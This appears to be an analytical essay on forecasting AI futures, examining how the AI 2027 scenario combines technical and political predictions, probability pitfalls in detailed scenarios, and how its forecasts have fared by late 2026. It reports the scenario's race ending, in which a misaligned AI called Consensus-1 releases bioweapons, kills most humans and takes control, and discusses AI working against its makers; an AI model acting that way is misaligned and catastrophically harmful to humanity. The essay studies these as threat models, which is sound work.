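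Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, aims to spare them this work by collecting the pushes for all periods at the beginning. For each period, the analyst selects the consistent scenario that the most starting points lead to, and then joins these scenarios into a chain. Zhao calls this chain the most probable path, but a count of starting points is not a probability, because it treats every starting point as equally likely and can change with the succession rule, as it does in the example. Zhao acknowledges that with symmetrical pushes, very good and very bad futures get equal counts, so the chain might jump from one to the other between periods. To address this, Zhao suggests adding weights by hand or letting experts vote, which reintroduces judgement.

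*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines cross-impact balance with panels of experts simulated by AI. Its analysis runs from 2025 to 2050 and can include shocks that change the totals within a period. Simulated panels should make it much easier to try different pushes. When they judge government behaviour, though, their scores may depend heavily on the role and rules they are given, as did the choices of the language models that played national leaders. If a panel of simulated diplomats scores fear of AI at −3 and a panel of simulated generals scores it at +1, the analyst still has to decide which score to use.

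### Passing results between story and model

Cross-impact balance describes the pace of AI with a word such as "fast". A scenario that needs dates, growth rates or numbers of chips also has to agree with a quantitative model. Environmental researchers have an approach for this called *story-and-simulation*:

1. Writers draft a story about how society and policy develop.
2. They turn its main assumptions into numbers that a model can use.
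3. Modellers run the model and report the results.
4. The writers revise the story wherever the results contradict it, and the process starts again.

An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose a model of AI progress predicts an automated coder at the start of 2029 if governments do nothing. Restrictions of strictness *x*, from 0 for none to 1 for the strictest possible, delay it by *d* years, where

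d = 4x

The writers judge that governments would be less strict if the danger seemed further away:

x = 0.8 − 0.15d

The first draft starts with no delay (*d* = 0), so governments impose restrictions of strictness 0.8. The model then gives a delay of 3.2 years. If the team stops here, it will publish a story in which governments severely restrict a technology that they now expect in 2032. By the writers' own judgement, a date that distant would lead to a strictness of only 0.32. Running the model again with that strictness gives a delay of about 1.3 years, and the next round gives 2.4. The results eventually settle at a strictness of 0.5 and a delay of two years, which satisfy both equations.

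Passing results back and forth doesn't always work. Suppose governments relax twice as quickly, so that 0.15 becomes 0.3. The first round again gives a delay of 3.2 years. With a delay that long, governments would impose no restrictions, so the delay returns to zero, and the story and model keep alternating between these two results. There is a consistent answer, with a strictness of about 0.36 and a delay of about a year and a half, but the team has to solve the equations simultaneously to find it. Writers and modellers can therefore keep disagreeing even when their assumptions are compatible.

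Teams in energy research often recommend several rounds but rarely carry them out. In one environmental exercise, participants' numbers changed substantially between rounds, and the researchers concluded that teams need at least two rounds and preferably three. One reason is that step 2 is difficult. One person might read "Governments impose strict controls" as a strictness of 0.6 and another as 0.9, which in the example would mean a delay of 2.4 years or 3.6 years.

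The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) notes that the approach seems to assume that a suitable model already exists and that the team must fit the story to it. AI scenarios have such a model only for their technical half. The equation for *x* would have to come from experts, tabletop exercises or the scenario writers.

Agreement between the story and the model is also weak evidence that either is right if the same people control both. Editing AI 2027's story and supplements together should have removed many contradictions, but it could not reveal a mistake its writers made in both. If they overestimated how much AI speeds up research, the model would produce dates that are too early, the story would show governments alarmed by such fast progress, and the two would still agree.

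### Checking that everyone can use the technology

The last test is whether every actor in the scenario responds to the technology available to them. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies this test to the ending in which humanity dies. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI rapidly gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same.

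In the race ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They spread silently before a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill most of the survivors. In the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, and people can upload their minds to computers. Buterin asks why people with such technology have no better protection against disease.

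He makes similar arguments about other ways an AI might overpower humanity:

| Threat | Defence that the story's technology should allow | What Buterin concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, constant testing for unknown viruses, rapid improvements to people's immune systems | A biological war would still be extremely dangerous, and these defences would not stop tiny killer drones or "mirror life" built from reversed molecules |
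| Hacking | AI that finds the flaws in software before its release, and hardware that people can verify | An attacker who alone had such an AI would find many flaws at first, and many security experts are less optimistic |
| Persuasion | Personal AI systems loyal to their users, and a less uniform media | Universal adoption would be very difficult on the scenario's timeline |

Buterin roughly estimates that better air might cut transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 gives between 0.7 and 1, so an outbreak would stop growing. But Buterin's overall range is a reduction of 10 to 20 times, and at 10, each case would still infect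 1.2 to 1.8 people. His claim that these measures would stop even measles therefore holds only in the upper part of his range, and an AI could design something more infectious than measles.

Buterin's general argument doesn't depend on these numbers. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. Someone defending this scenario can't reply that buildings take years to refit, because its economy builds at extraordinary speed. A writer who wants factories to go up quickly and air filters slowly has to explain who is delaying the filters. The defences don't need to be perfect either. Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

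The weak point is that the second-strongest AI may not be independent. Buterin says his defences rely on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all of their defences at once. It must also not control information so tightly that nobody wants to build defences. In the race ending, Consensus-1 controls the world by mid-2030, so at least the first condition has probably failed.

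The objection is more persuasive about the years before one AI controlled everything, when governments, cities and companies had rapidly improving technology and good reasons to distrust both their rivals and the leading AI. AI 2027 needs to explain why hardly any of them built their own defences. One possible explanation is that people trusted an AI that had just cured cancer. That would be a forecast of political behaviour, and readers could ask whether China's military, for example, would be so trusting.

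The same question applies to the attacker. If Consensus-1 saw filters and virus sensors going up, it might choose drones instead, or attack before the work was finished. A government that saw its rival building strong defences might reason in the same way, since a country that feels safe from retaliation is more dangerous to its enemies. A scenario that includes these responses could end in a better-protected world, an earlier war or a bargain. In scenario scrutiny, people examine actors' choices in a similar way, but usually in a story where a proposed policy succeeds.

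A cross-impact matrix can help a writer notice missing responses. If it shows fast progress having a strong effect on the leading AI's power but has an empty cell for the effect on everyone else's defences, somebody has to justify the empty cell. This works only if the analysts included defences as a factor, and most of the AI grids described earlier leave them out. Buterin found the omission by taking one side's technology and asking what the other side would do with it. A writer can do the same for every major invention in a draft, without any mathematics.

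## Why added detail lowers probability but can raise belief

A scenario can pass every consistency test and still be very unlikely. Each event a writer adds is another way for the scenario to be wrong, yet readers often find the longer version easier to believe because each event helps explain the next.

### What each event costs

In this invented chain, each probability assumes that the events above it have already happened:

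| Event | Probability, given the events above | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is fast | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| America races | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| China steals the weights of the best American model | 0.4 | 0.072 |
| Talks between the two governments fail | 0.7 | 0.05 |

Only the first event belongs to the technical half. The other three are political, and although none is far-fetched, together they cut the probability from 30% to about 5%. By the joint-probability identity, adding an event can never raise the scenario's probability, and leaves it unchanged only if the event is certain given the others.

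The 5% is the probability of the whole story. Talks could also fail without a theft, or after slow progress, so the probability that they fail is higher than 5%.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, uses the same arithmetic against AI 2027. He supposes that the scenario needs eight developments, treats them as independent, and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The product is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

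This number depends almost entirely on his assumptions. Many developments in AI 2027 make later ones more likely, so their conditional probabilities could be far above 5%. At 50% each, the product would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. The result also depends on how many steps he chose. If Marcus had described the same events as four larger steps and given each 5%, he would have got one in 160,000. Dividing a step into smaller ones doesn't make the events less likely, so the smaller steps must have higher probabilities. Marcus is right that the exact scenario is improbable, which Kokotajlo also accepts, but his calculation doesn't show how improbable it is.

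### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of several events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, asked one group about an outcome alone and another group about the same outcome together with a possible cause. They had put similar questions to 245 Canadian students that April. Everyone chose from nine probabilities, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The table gives the geometric means, a kind of average that a few high answers affect less:

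| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | America and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend all relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

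The forecasters rated an invasion followed by a break as more than three times as likely as a break, even though a break could also happen without an invasion.

Because each person saw only one version, no forecaster contradicted themselves. The lower estimate may also be the mistaken one. Perhaps the invasion reminded people of a realistic route to a break, and 0.47% was a reasonable estimate. In that case, the group asked about the break alone should have answered at least 0.47%, but answered lower because its members didn't think of Poland. A detailed AI scenario could help readers in the same way. Someone who had never considered the theft of model weights might be right to raise their estimate of a crisis between America and China after reading about such a theft.

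Other experiments leave less room for this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman asked each of 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question, which cannot be right because the second group is part of the first.

The link between age and heart attacks was partly responsible for the error. In a version where students chose the more probable of two statements, 58% made the error when both facts concerned the same man, but only 29% did when the age belonged to one man and the heart attacks to an unrelated man.

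Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur, and that the first judgement then raises the second. In the invented chain, a reader might put the probability that America would race if AI progress were fast at 0.6, and then remember fast progress and a race as a fairly likely combination, although its probability is 0.18.

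Adding a motive has a similar effect, which matters for the political half of a scenario. Tversky and Kahneman described a man under police investigation to 171 students and asked them to rank the conclusions the police might reach by how likely they were. Half the students saw the statement that he had killed an employee. The other half saw that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and they ranked this higher on average, although it can't be more likely because it excludes every other reason for the killing. In similar problems, adding a motive tended to have this effect when the motive was plausible but didn't come to mind at once.

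Political storylines often explain events by giving the actors motives. In AI 2027, the Chinese leaders' belief that they have only one chance makes the theft easier to understand. But a theft for this reason is less likely than a theft for any reason, and a reader who finds the motive convincing may overlook this.

Stories about successful plans can also mislead. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make outcomes that need a series of likely steps seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. If a treaty needs ten things to go right, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the treaty has only about a 35% chance of succeeding. No single failure is likely, so a reader who checks the story step by step may find nothing to object to. The low odds that the AI Futures Project gives Plan A help correct this impression.

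### Experts whose probabilities added up to 158%

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tested scenario exercises, which consultants often recommend as a cure for overconfidence, on political experts. The scenarios were about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards.

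The experts had imagined specific futures, such as Quebec leaving and Alberta then moving closer to the United States. Each future seemed more likely once they had pictured it, but they did not lower their probabilities for the other futures enough to offset the increase. The exercise also made them less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that never happened.

The experts most affected were "foxes" who specialised in the subject. Tetlock calls open-minded experts foxes and those who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise hedgehogs were less affected because they tend to dismiss strange possibilities. This is worrying for writers of AI scenarios, who look for open-minded specialists to review their work.

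Rescaling the probabilities afterwards so that they sum to 100% would not remove the inflation caused by added detail. Suppose an expert begins with a 70% chance that Canada stays together and a 30% chance that it breaks up. After imagining several kinds of break-up, the expert still gives 70% to unity but now gives the break-ups 88% in total. Dividing both figures by 1.58 gives 44% for unity and 56% for break-up, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. In the terms used in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), rescaling restores coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability, but not correspondence, which means agreeing with what happens.

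Later experience suggests that scenario thinking doesn't have to make forecasts worse. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes how the Good Judgment Project, a large research programme that Tetlock helped to lead, trained some forecasters in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios. The scenario training took less than an hour a year and covered assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases. It also taught people that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins calls the project's training a rare exception to the weak record of attempts to train people out of their biases. The rule about totals may have prevented the inflated probabilities that Tetlock saw earlier, though the forecasters learned it alongside several other techniques.

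### What detail is good for

A detailed scenario is almost always less likely than a vague one, so it makes more sense to compare it with scenarios of similar detail. A scenario with a 1% chance could still be the most likely of thousands. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that AI 2027 was his team's best guess but only one path in a branching tree.

A detailed scenario could also be more useful than a safer prediction. Tversky and Kahneman warn about scenarios, but they also argue that a forecast's value depends on both how probable it is and how much it tells people if it is true. A prediction that inflation will be between 6% and 9% can be more useful than a prediction that it will be between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

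Calling a story the most likely of its length is still a strong claim, and it isn't true of the invented chain. A version of the first three events in which China doesn't steal the weights has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.108, compared with 0.072 for the version in which it does.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't guarantee the most likely story. Suppose America races with a probability of 0.6, and a race is equally likely to end in a treaty or a war, so each of those stories has a probability of 0.3. If America shows restraint, a lasting pause follows with a probability of 0.9, which gives that story a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. A writer who takes the more likely option at each step will start with the race and miss the most likely complete story. The race ending of AI 2027 could have this problem, although its authors rewrote the scenario many times,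 which gave them a chance to notice more likely paths.

Writing in detail can also uncover unexamined assumptions. Kokotajlo's favourite example came from a tabletop exercise in which players asked superhuman AI systems to build reliable lie detectors. America and China could then question each other's leaders every day about treaty violations, which made a treaty much easier to trust. The American President also used the detectors to test the loyalty of his own side, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The exercise showed the team that its expectations about treaties had depended on an unstated technical assumption that leaders could lie undetected, though it is not evidence that such detectors will exist.

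Detail also makes it easier for others to disagree. Scott Alexander hoped that readers would find AI 2027 concrete enough to reject and then write their own version. Lunt, who quotes this hope in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, did so. But Kokotajlo said that a contest for new scenarios attracted only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

### When the warning survives

People who accept that the details of AI 2027 are unlikely often reply that its warning doesn't depend on them. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, considers the scenario's timeline a small problem and asks whether readers would feel much better if it were 20 years longer.

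Whether this reply works depends on the futures outside the story:

P(disaster) = P(story) × P(disaster given story) + P(other futures) × P(disaster given other futures)

Suppose the story has a 5% chance of happening and leads to disaster half the time. If other futures lead to disaster 30% of the time, the total risk is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 31%. Ruling out the story would lower the risk only to 30%, so a critic who did so would barely weaken the warning. If other futures lead to disaster only 1% of the time, the total risk is about 3.5%, and ruling out the story would lower it to 1%, so most of the warning depends on the story.

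The defender therefore needs a separate argument for the 30%. AI 2027 can illustrate how a disaster might happen, but it provides little evidence about how often disasters happen in other futures.

The reply is strongest when many other events could have the same effect as the disputed one. The theft of Agent-2 increases the pressure to race, but so might a Chinese breakthrough or a blockade of Taiwan. The reply is weakest when every path depends on the same event. If developers found a reliable way to give AI the right goals, every version of a takeover by misaligned AI would become much less likely, however many routes a writer had listed. Misuse by governments would still be possible, but a writer would have to warn about that separately.

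A change to a scenario can also weaken a particular recommendation without weakening the general warning. Adding 20 years to AI 2027's timeline would leave good reasons to study AI safety, but it would weaken the case for emergency measures this year. If nobody is likely to steal model weights, the scenario gives less support to spending heavily on protecting them. Marcus rejects much of AI 2027's mechanism and thinks it underestimates the time left to prepare by years or even decades, yet he agrees that the world is not ready and should get moving.

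Defending a warning by listing other routes to disaster is also risky, because it repeats the exercise in which Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to 158%. Ten separate routes may each seem to deserve 15%, but those estimates add up to 150%. Anyone who makes this argument should first estimate the total probability of disaster, taking into account the futures without one, and then divide it among the routes.

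### Remedies

Estimating the technical and political halves separately makes the arithmetic harder to ignore. Tversky and Kahneman tested a simple version of this with their health survey. They asked some students to estimate the share of men over 55 before estimating how many were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. They also tried asking for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages:

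| Form of the question | Students | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with men over 55 estimated separately | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, with men over 55 estimated separately | 360 | 11% |

A scenario writer could use both changes. For example, out of 100 imagined futures, AI progress might be fast in 30. Of those 30, America also races in 18, of which China also steals the weights in about 7, and talks also fail in about 5 of those. The experiment is encouraging, but 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men, and the experiment tested only whether the students' answers were coherent.

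Breaking a story into parts can also make the final number too low, as Marcus's calculation shows. If a forecaster sets each of four probabilities at three-quarters of its correct value, their product is only about a third of the correct figure. Forecasters can check for this by also estimating the probability of the whole story directly and looking for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

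Kokotajlo hopes that readers who see several branches will be less likely to mistake one of them for the future. Tetlock's results suggest that the branches should come with probabilities that add up to 100%, including one for futures that none of the branches describe. Without these probabilities, readers may come to believe in more of the branches.

Writers should also mark what they have assumed, and word this carefully. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) note in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners often call their futures plausible instead of giving probabilities. In an experiment reported in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) found that people gave similar values whether they were asked what was "plausible" or what was "probable". Only "surprising" produced more extreme answers. Calling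 a scenario plausible may therefore do little to stop people reading it as a prediction. "We assume that America offers a deal, and we think this is unlikely" would be much harder to misread.

Short-term forecasts can help readers judge which scenario is emerging. Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probabilities in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021). As Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes, forecasters answer clusters of questions whose answers would give early signs of each scenario.

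In the invented chain, for example, America races with a probability of 0.6 if progress is fast. Suppose Congress would fund an emergency AI programme with a probability of 0.5 if America were going to race and 0.1 if it were not. If Congress funds the programme, the probability of a race rises to

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88

If Congress doesn't, it falls to about 0.45. The question is worth asking because either answer changes the forecast.

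Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turn this idea into a full procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint RAND and Metaculus publication. A team identifies the forces behind each scenario and the signs that would reveal them, then turns the signs into questions that events can settle. It chooses the questions whose answers would most help a decision, and revises the scenarios when forecasts change or events prove an assumption wrong. The method is exploratory, so its value for AI scenarios is still uncertain.

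Conditional forecasts separate what a writer assumes from what the writer predicts, but experts forecast better under some assumptions than others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that experts' advantage grew when forecasts assumed Iran would get the bomb before 2022 and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war before then. Perhaps the experts' knowledge still applied with one more nuclear power but not after a nuclear war. If so, specialists may be able to say something useful about how Congress would respond to stolen model weights, but much less about how governments would behave once AI did all AI research.

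## How the two halves have fared, and what readers made of them

By late November 2026, about 20 of the 33 months between AI 2027's publication and the end of 2027 had passed. The scenario's passages about 2025 and 2026 are mostly about technology, and most of its big government decisions come in 2027. The technical half therefore has a provisional grade, but very little of the political half has been tested.

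### Grading the technical half

The most detailed grading comes from AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the 2025 passages with events and estimated a pace of progress for each quantity. A pace of 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
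|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The team grouped the predictions into categories, such as computing power and revenue, and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The team sensibly preferred the lower, less flattering figure because they were much less sure what a given amount of computing power would achieve than how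 much there would be.

The team put a mistaken curve on the scenario's website, which made the grade harder to interpret. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve. Readers who relied on the graph would therefore conclude that AI progress was about a third slower than forecast, even though it roughly matched the model.

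The estimate of how much AI speeds up research has a similar problem. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which software developers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had previously believed for early 2025. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from a starting value that was too high.

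The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents that book trips or order food struggled to find users, as predicted, while coding agents spread quickly. Some predictions were easy, such as that companies would train models to follow a written specification of how to behave, which they were already doing in April 2025. Others were harder to score, including the prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, in which a chatbot told a user to die. The team were unsure whether the "MechaHitler" episode of 2025 counted against them, because users' prompts had partly caused it.

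A pace can be converted into dates. If an event comes *m* months after April 2025 in the story and real events move at pace *v*, it arrives *m*/*v* months after that date. In AI 2027, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence runs from about month 21 to month 33.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
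| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The first row agrees with the team's own conversion. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The other rows matter because the team's estimate of the pace has risen, to "more like 75%" in July 2026 and 70–90% in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

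### Outside graders and the November reversal

The authors chose what to count, how to weigh it and how to treat their own mistakes. They also published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction, so anyone can redo the work, but few outsiders have produced a comparable overall figure. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) made an early attempt in July 2025, when about 13% of the time to the story's fully self-improving AI had passed, and concluded that agents were behind schedule. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), written a year after the scenario was published, judged that it had been right about the uneven success of agents, contrasting OpenAI's disappointing shopping tool with the enormous progress in coding. But it took its figure for the overall pace from the authors, so it doesn't confirm that figure.

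Comparing AI 2027 with other forecasts is more informative than grading it alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 to be 88%, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. AI 2027 also overestimated the SWE-bench score, but its revenue forecast was more accurate. The AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis, so this isn't fully independent evidence either.

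Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts were too cautious, and the general public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, so a good record on politics evidently didn't carry over to AI capability. Skill at forecasting AI may likewise not carry over to politics, so a writer who is right about AI has not shown that they can predict governments.

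The AI Futures Project changed its verdict on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. All the team's forecasters now think that, if nobody deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. These forecasts replace the August dates given earlier.

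"Five months ahead" and "70–90% as fast" are less contradictory than they sound. The August figure came from comparing a range of the scenario's predictions with events, while the November figure uses one measure at one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their methods gave dates ranging from February 2027, the median in a version of their model that matched the 1.7 estimate, to mid-2028, from an extrapolation of how productive staff say they are.

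Other observers haven't settled the question. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. On OpenAI's research tasks, the 80% time horizon that Naam relies on has grown far more slowly than AI 2027 predicts. The scenario correctly predicted that AI companies would concentrate on automating their own research and that this would start to speed them up. Its schedule could still prove a year too early or slightly too late.

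Several more predictions can be checked at the end of December. By then, AI in the scenario makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and is worth $2.5 trillion. In a central trajectory from the team's original model, AI also completes tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time by that date. That prediction may be hard to score, since Kinniment and colleagues report that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

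### What events say about the political half

The authors' grading barely covers the behaviour of states. In the 2025 passages they quote, the government appears once, when OpenBrain reassures it that a new model will refuse malicious requests. They graded the model's ability to help with hacking and bioweapons, but not the reassurance. A pace of 65% or 90% therefore applies only to the technology and business forecasts, and can't be used to judge the chance of a theft or a treaty.

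Few of the scenario's main political claims were due by late November 2026:

| Claim in AI 2027 | Date in the story | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American controls limit China's chips, and China smuggles some in | From mid-2025 | Broadly right, though the quantities are untested |
| China commits to a national AI push and pools its research under one company | Mid-2026 | Due, and no such merger appears to have become public |
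| Chinese intelligence steals the best American model | February 2027 | Not due |
| The American President declines to nationalise the leading company | February 2027 | Not due |
| A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to stop using a dangerous model | October 2027 | Not due |
| Vance wins the presidential election | November 2028 | Not due |

The claim about chips has the best support. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news reports, relays two from The Verge in late November. In the first, Nvidia, which had already stopped selling AI chips to China, also stopped shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its rules to limit China's access to computing power through data centres abroad. The second cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia chips not approved for export to China were running in at least two data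 centres there. So the controls are still in place, and some chips get past them. AI 2027 also has China smuggling in the equivalent of 450,000 H100s in a year, but reports of two data centres aren't enough to tell whether that number is too high or too low. Forecasting that existing controls would continue was also much easier than forecasting a change of policy.

China's national push is the most important political forecast whose date has passed. When the scenario appeared, private companies did most of China's AI development and officials concentrated on practical uses, so the forecast required a real change. Outsiders should have noticed if Beijing had openly merged the country's leading laboratories by mid-2026, as DeepCent's rise would suggest, but they could have missed a less visible commitment, such as secretly reserving chips for one company. On present evidence, the push probably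 did not happen by the forecast date, though it might happen later. The forecasters' own method allows for such a delay. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, one due in July 2026 would happen in December, but this adjustment works only if Chinese leaders respond to AI capability rather than act on fixed dates.

Diplomacy has moved towards international cooperation on AI, which the scenario's 2026 passages don't emphasise. Around the time AI 2040: Plan A appeared, China's top diplomat said Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global organisation for cooperation on AI, according to Semafor. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of a catastrophe for humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting. After they met, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for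 communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

In AI 2027, the dangers of AI come to dominate top-level politics only in the autumn of 2027, and China offers a treaty after that. Concern about catastrophe has reached the two presidents about a year earlier than in the scenario. This weakens the assumption that leaders would pay little attention until an AI had already begun to work against its makers. The race could still happen, because rivals can talk and race at the same time, as America and the Soviet Union did for decades.

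Some claims will be hard to score even when they are due. If China stole a model from a US company in February 2027, neither government would have much reason to say so, and the company might not know. AI 2027 also describes a world with essentially no meaningful regulation, and judging whether that came true requires first deciding which rules are meaningful.

### Two earlier forecasts

It has been possible to check *What 2026 Looks Like* against events for longer, but it mostly leaves out state behaviour. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. He was mostly judging its technology forecasts. Its claims about chip exports and AI propaganda are too few to show whether Kokotajlo forecasts governments well.

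Judging the essay's record also requires knowing what others expected at the time. Thane (2025), commenting on the essay, asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found it a rather boring default prediction, as many in AI circles found AI 2027 in 2025. If so, Kokotajlo deserves credit for listening to the right people and writing down what they expected, but somewhat less for seeing what they had missed.

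Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also combined the two halves, shows how a technical mistake can weaken the case for a national policy. The essay predicted AGI by 2027 and urged America to protect its lead over China. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. If strong models remain free to download, locking down American laboratories protects less of the country's lead.

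### Whether trust in one half spreads to the other

Vice President Vance is the most powerful known reader of AI 2027. In May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because of the race with China. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

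One critic concluded from this answer that AI 2027 had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously, while a defender thought it an immensely good sign that a vice-president would discuss one at all. The interview can't show which of them is right, because nobody knows what Vance would have said if he hadn't read the scenario. American officials had already seen new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade.

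The same critic argued that readers generally take AI 2027 as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. Much of the story is about the arms race. In it, China's AI is always misaligned and only an American AI might turn out to be safe, so making AI safe and beating China look like the same goal. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not intend this, and wrote in a footnote that they hoped their story would not come true. But readers who remember the spies better than the safety research take away the political half of the scenario, which has weaker evidence.

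Some Chinese outlets covered the forecasts of AI capability but left out the forecasts of state behaviour. Within days of AI 2027's publication, the mainstream outlets Sina Finance and The Paper carried an article whose timeline included the advances in AI but omitted every reference to China. An account on the video site Bilibili posted a long interview with two of the authors but cut it off before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. The writers or editors may have censored themselves, since the AI 2027 website remained open to Chinese readers. One blogger, who called the scenario science fiction, did mention the stolen model and Taiwan, but his post had only 24 views after two weeks.

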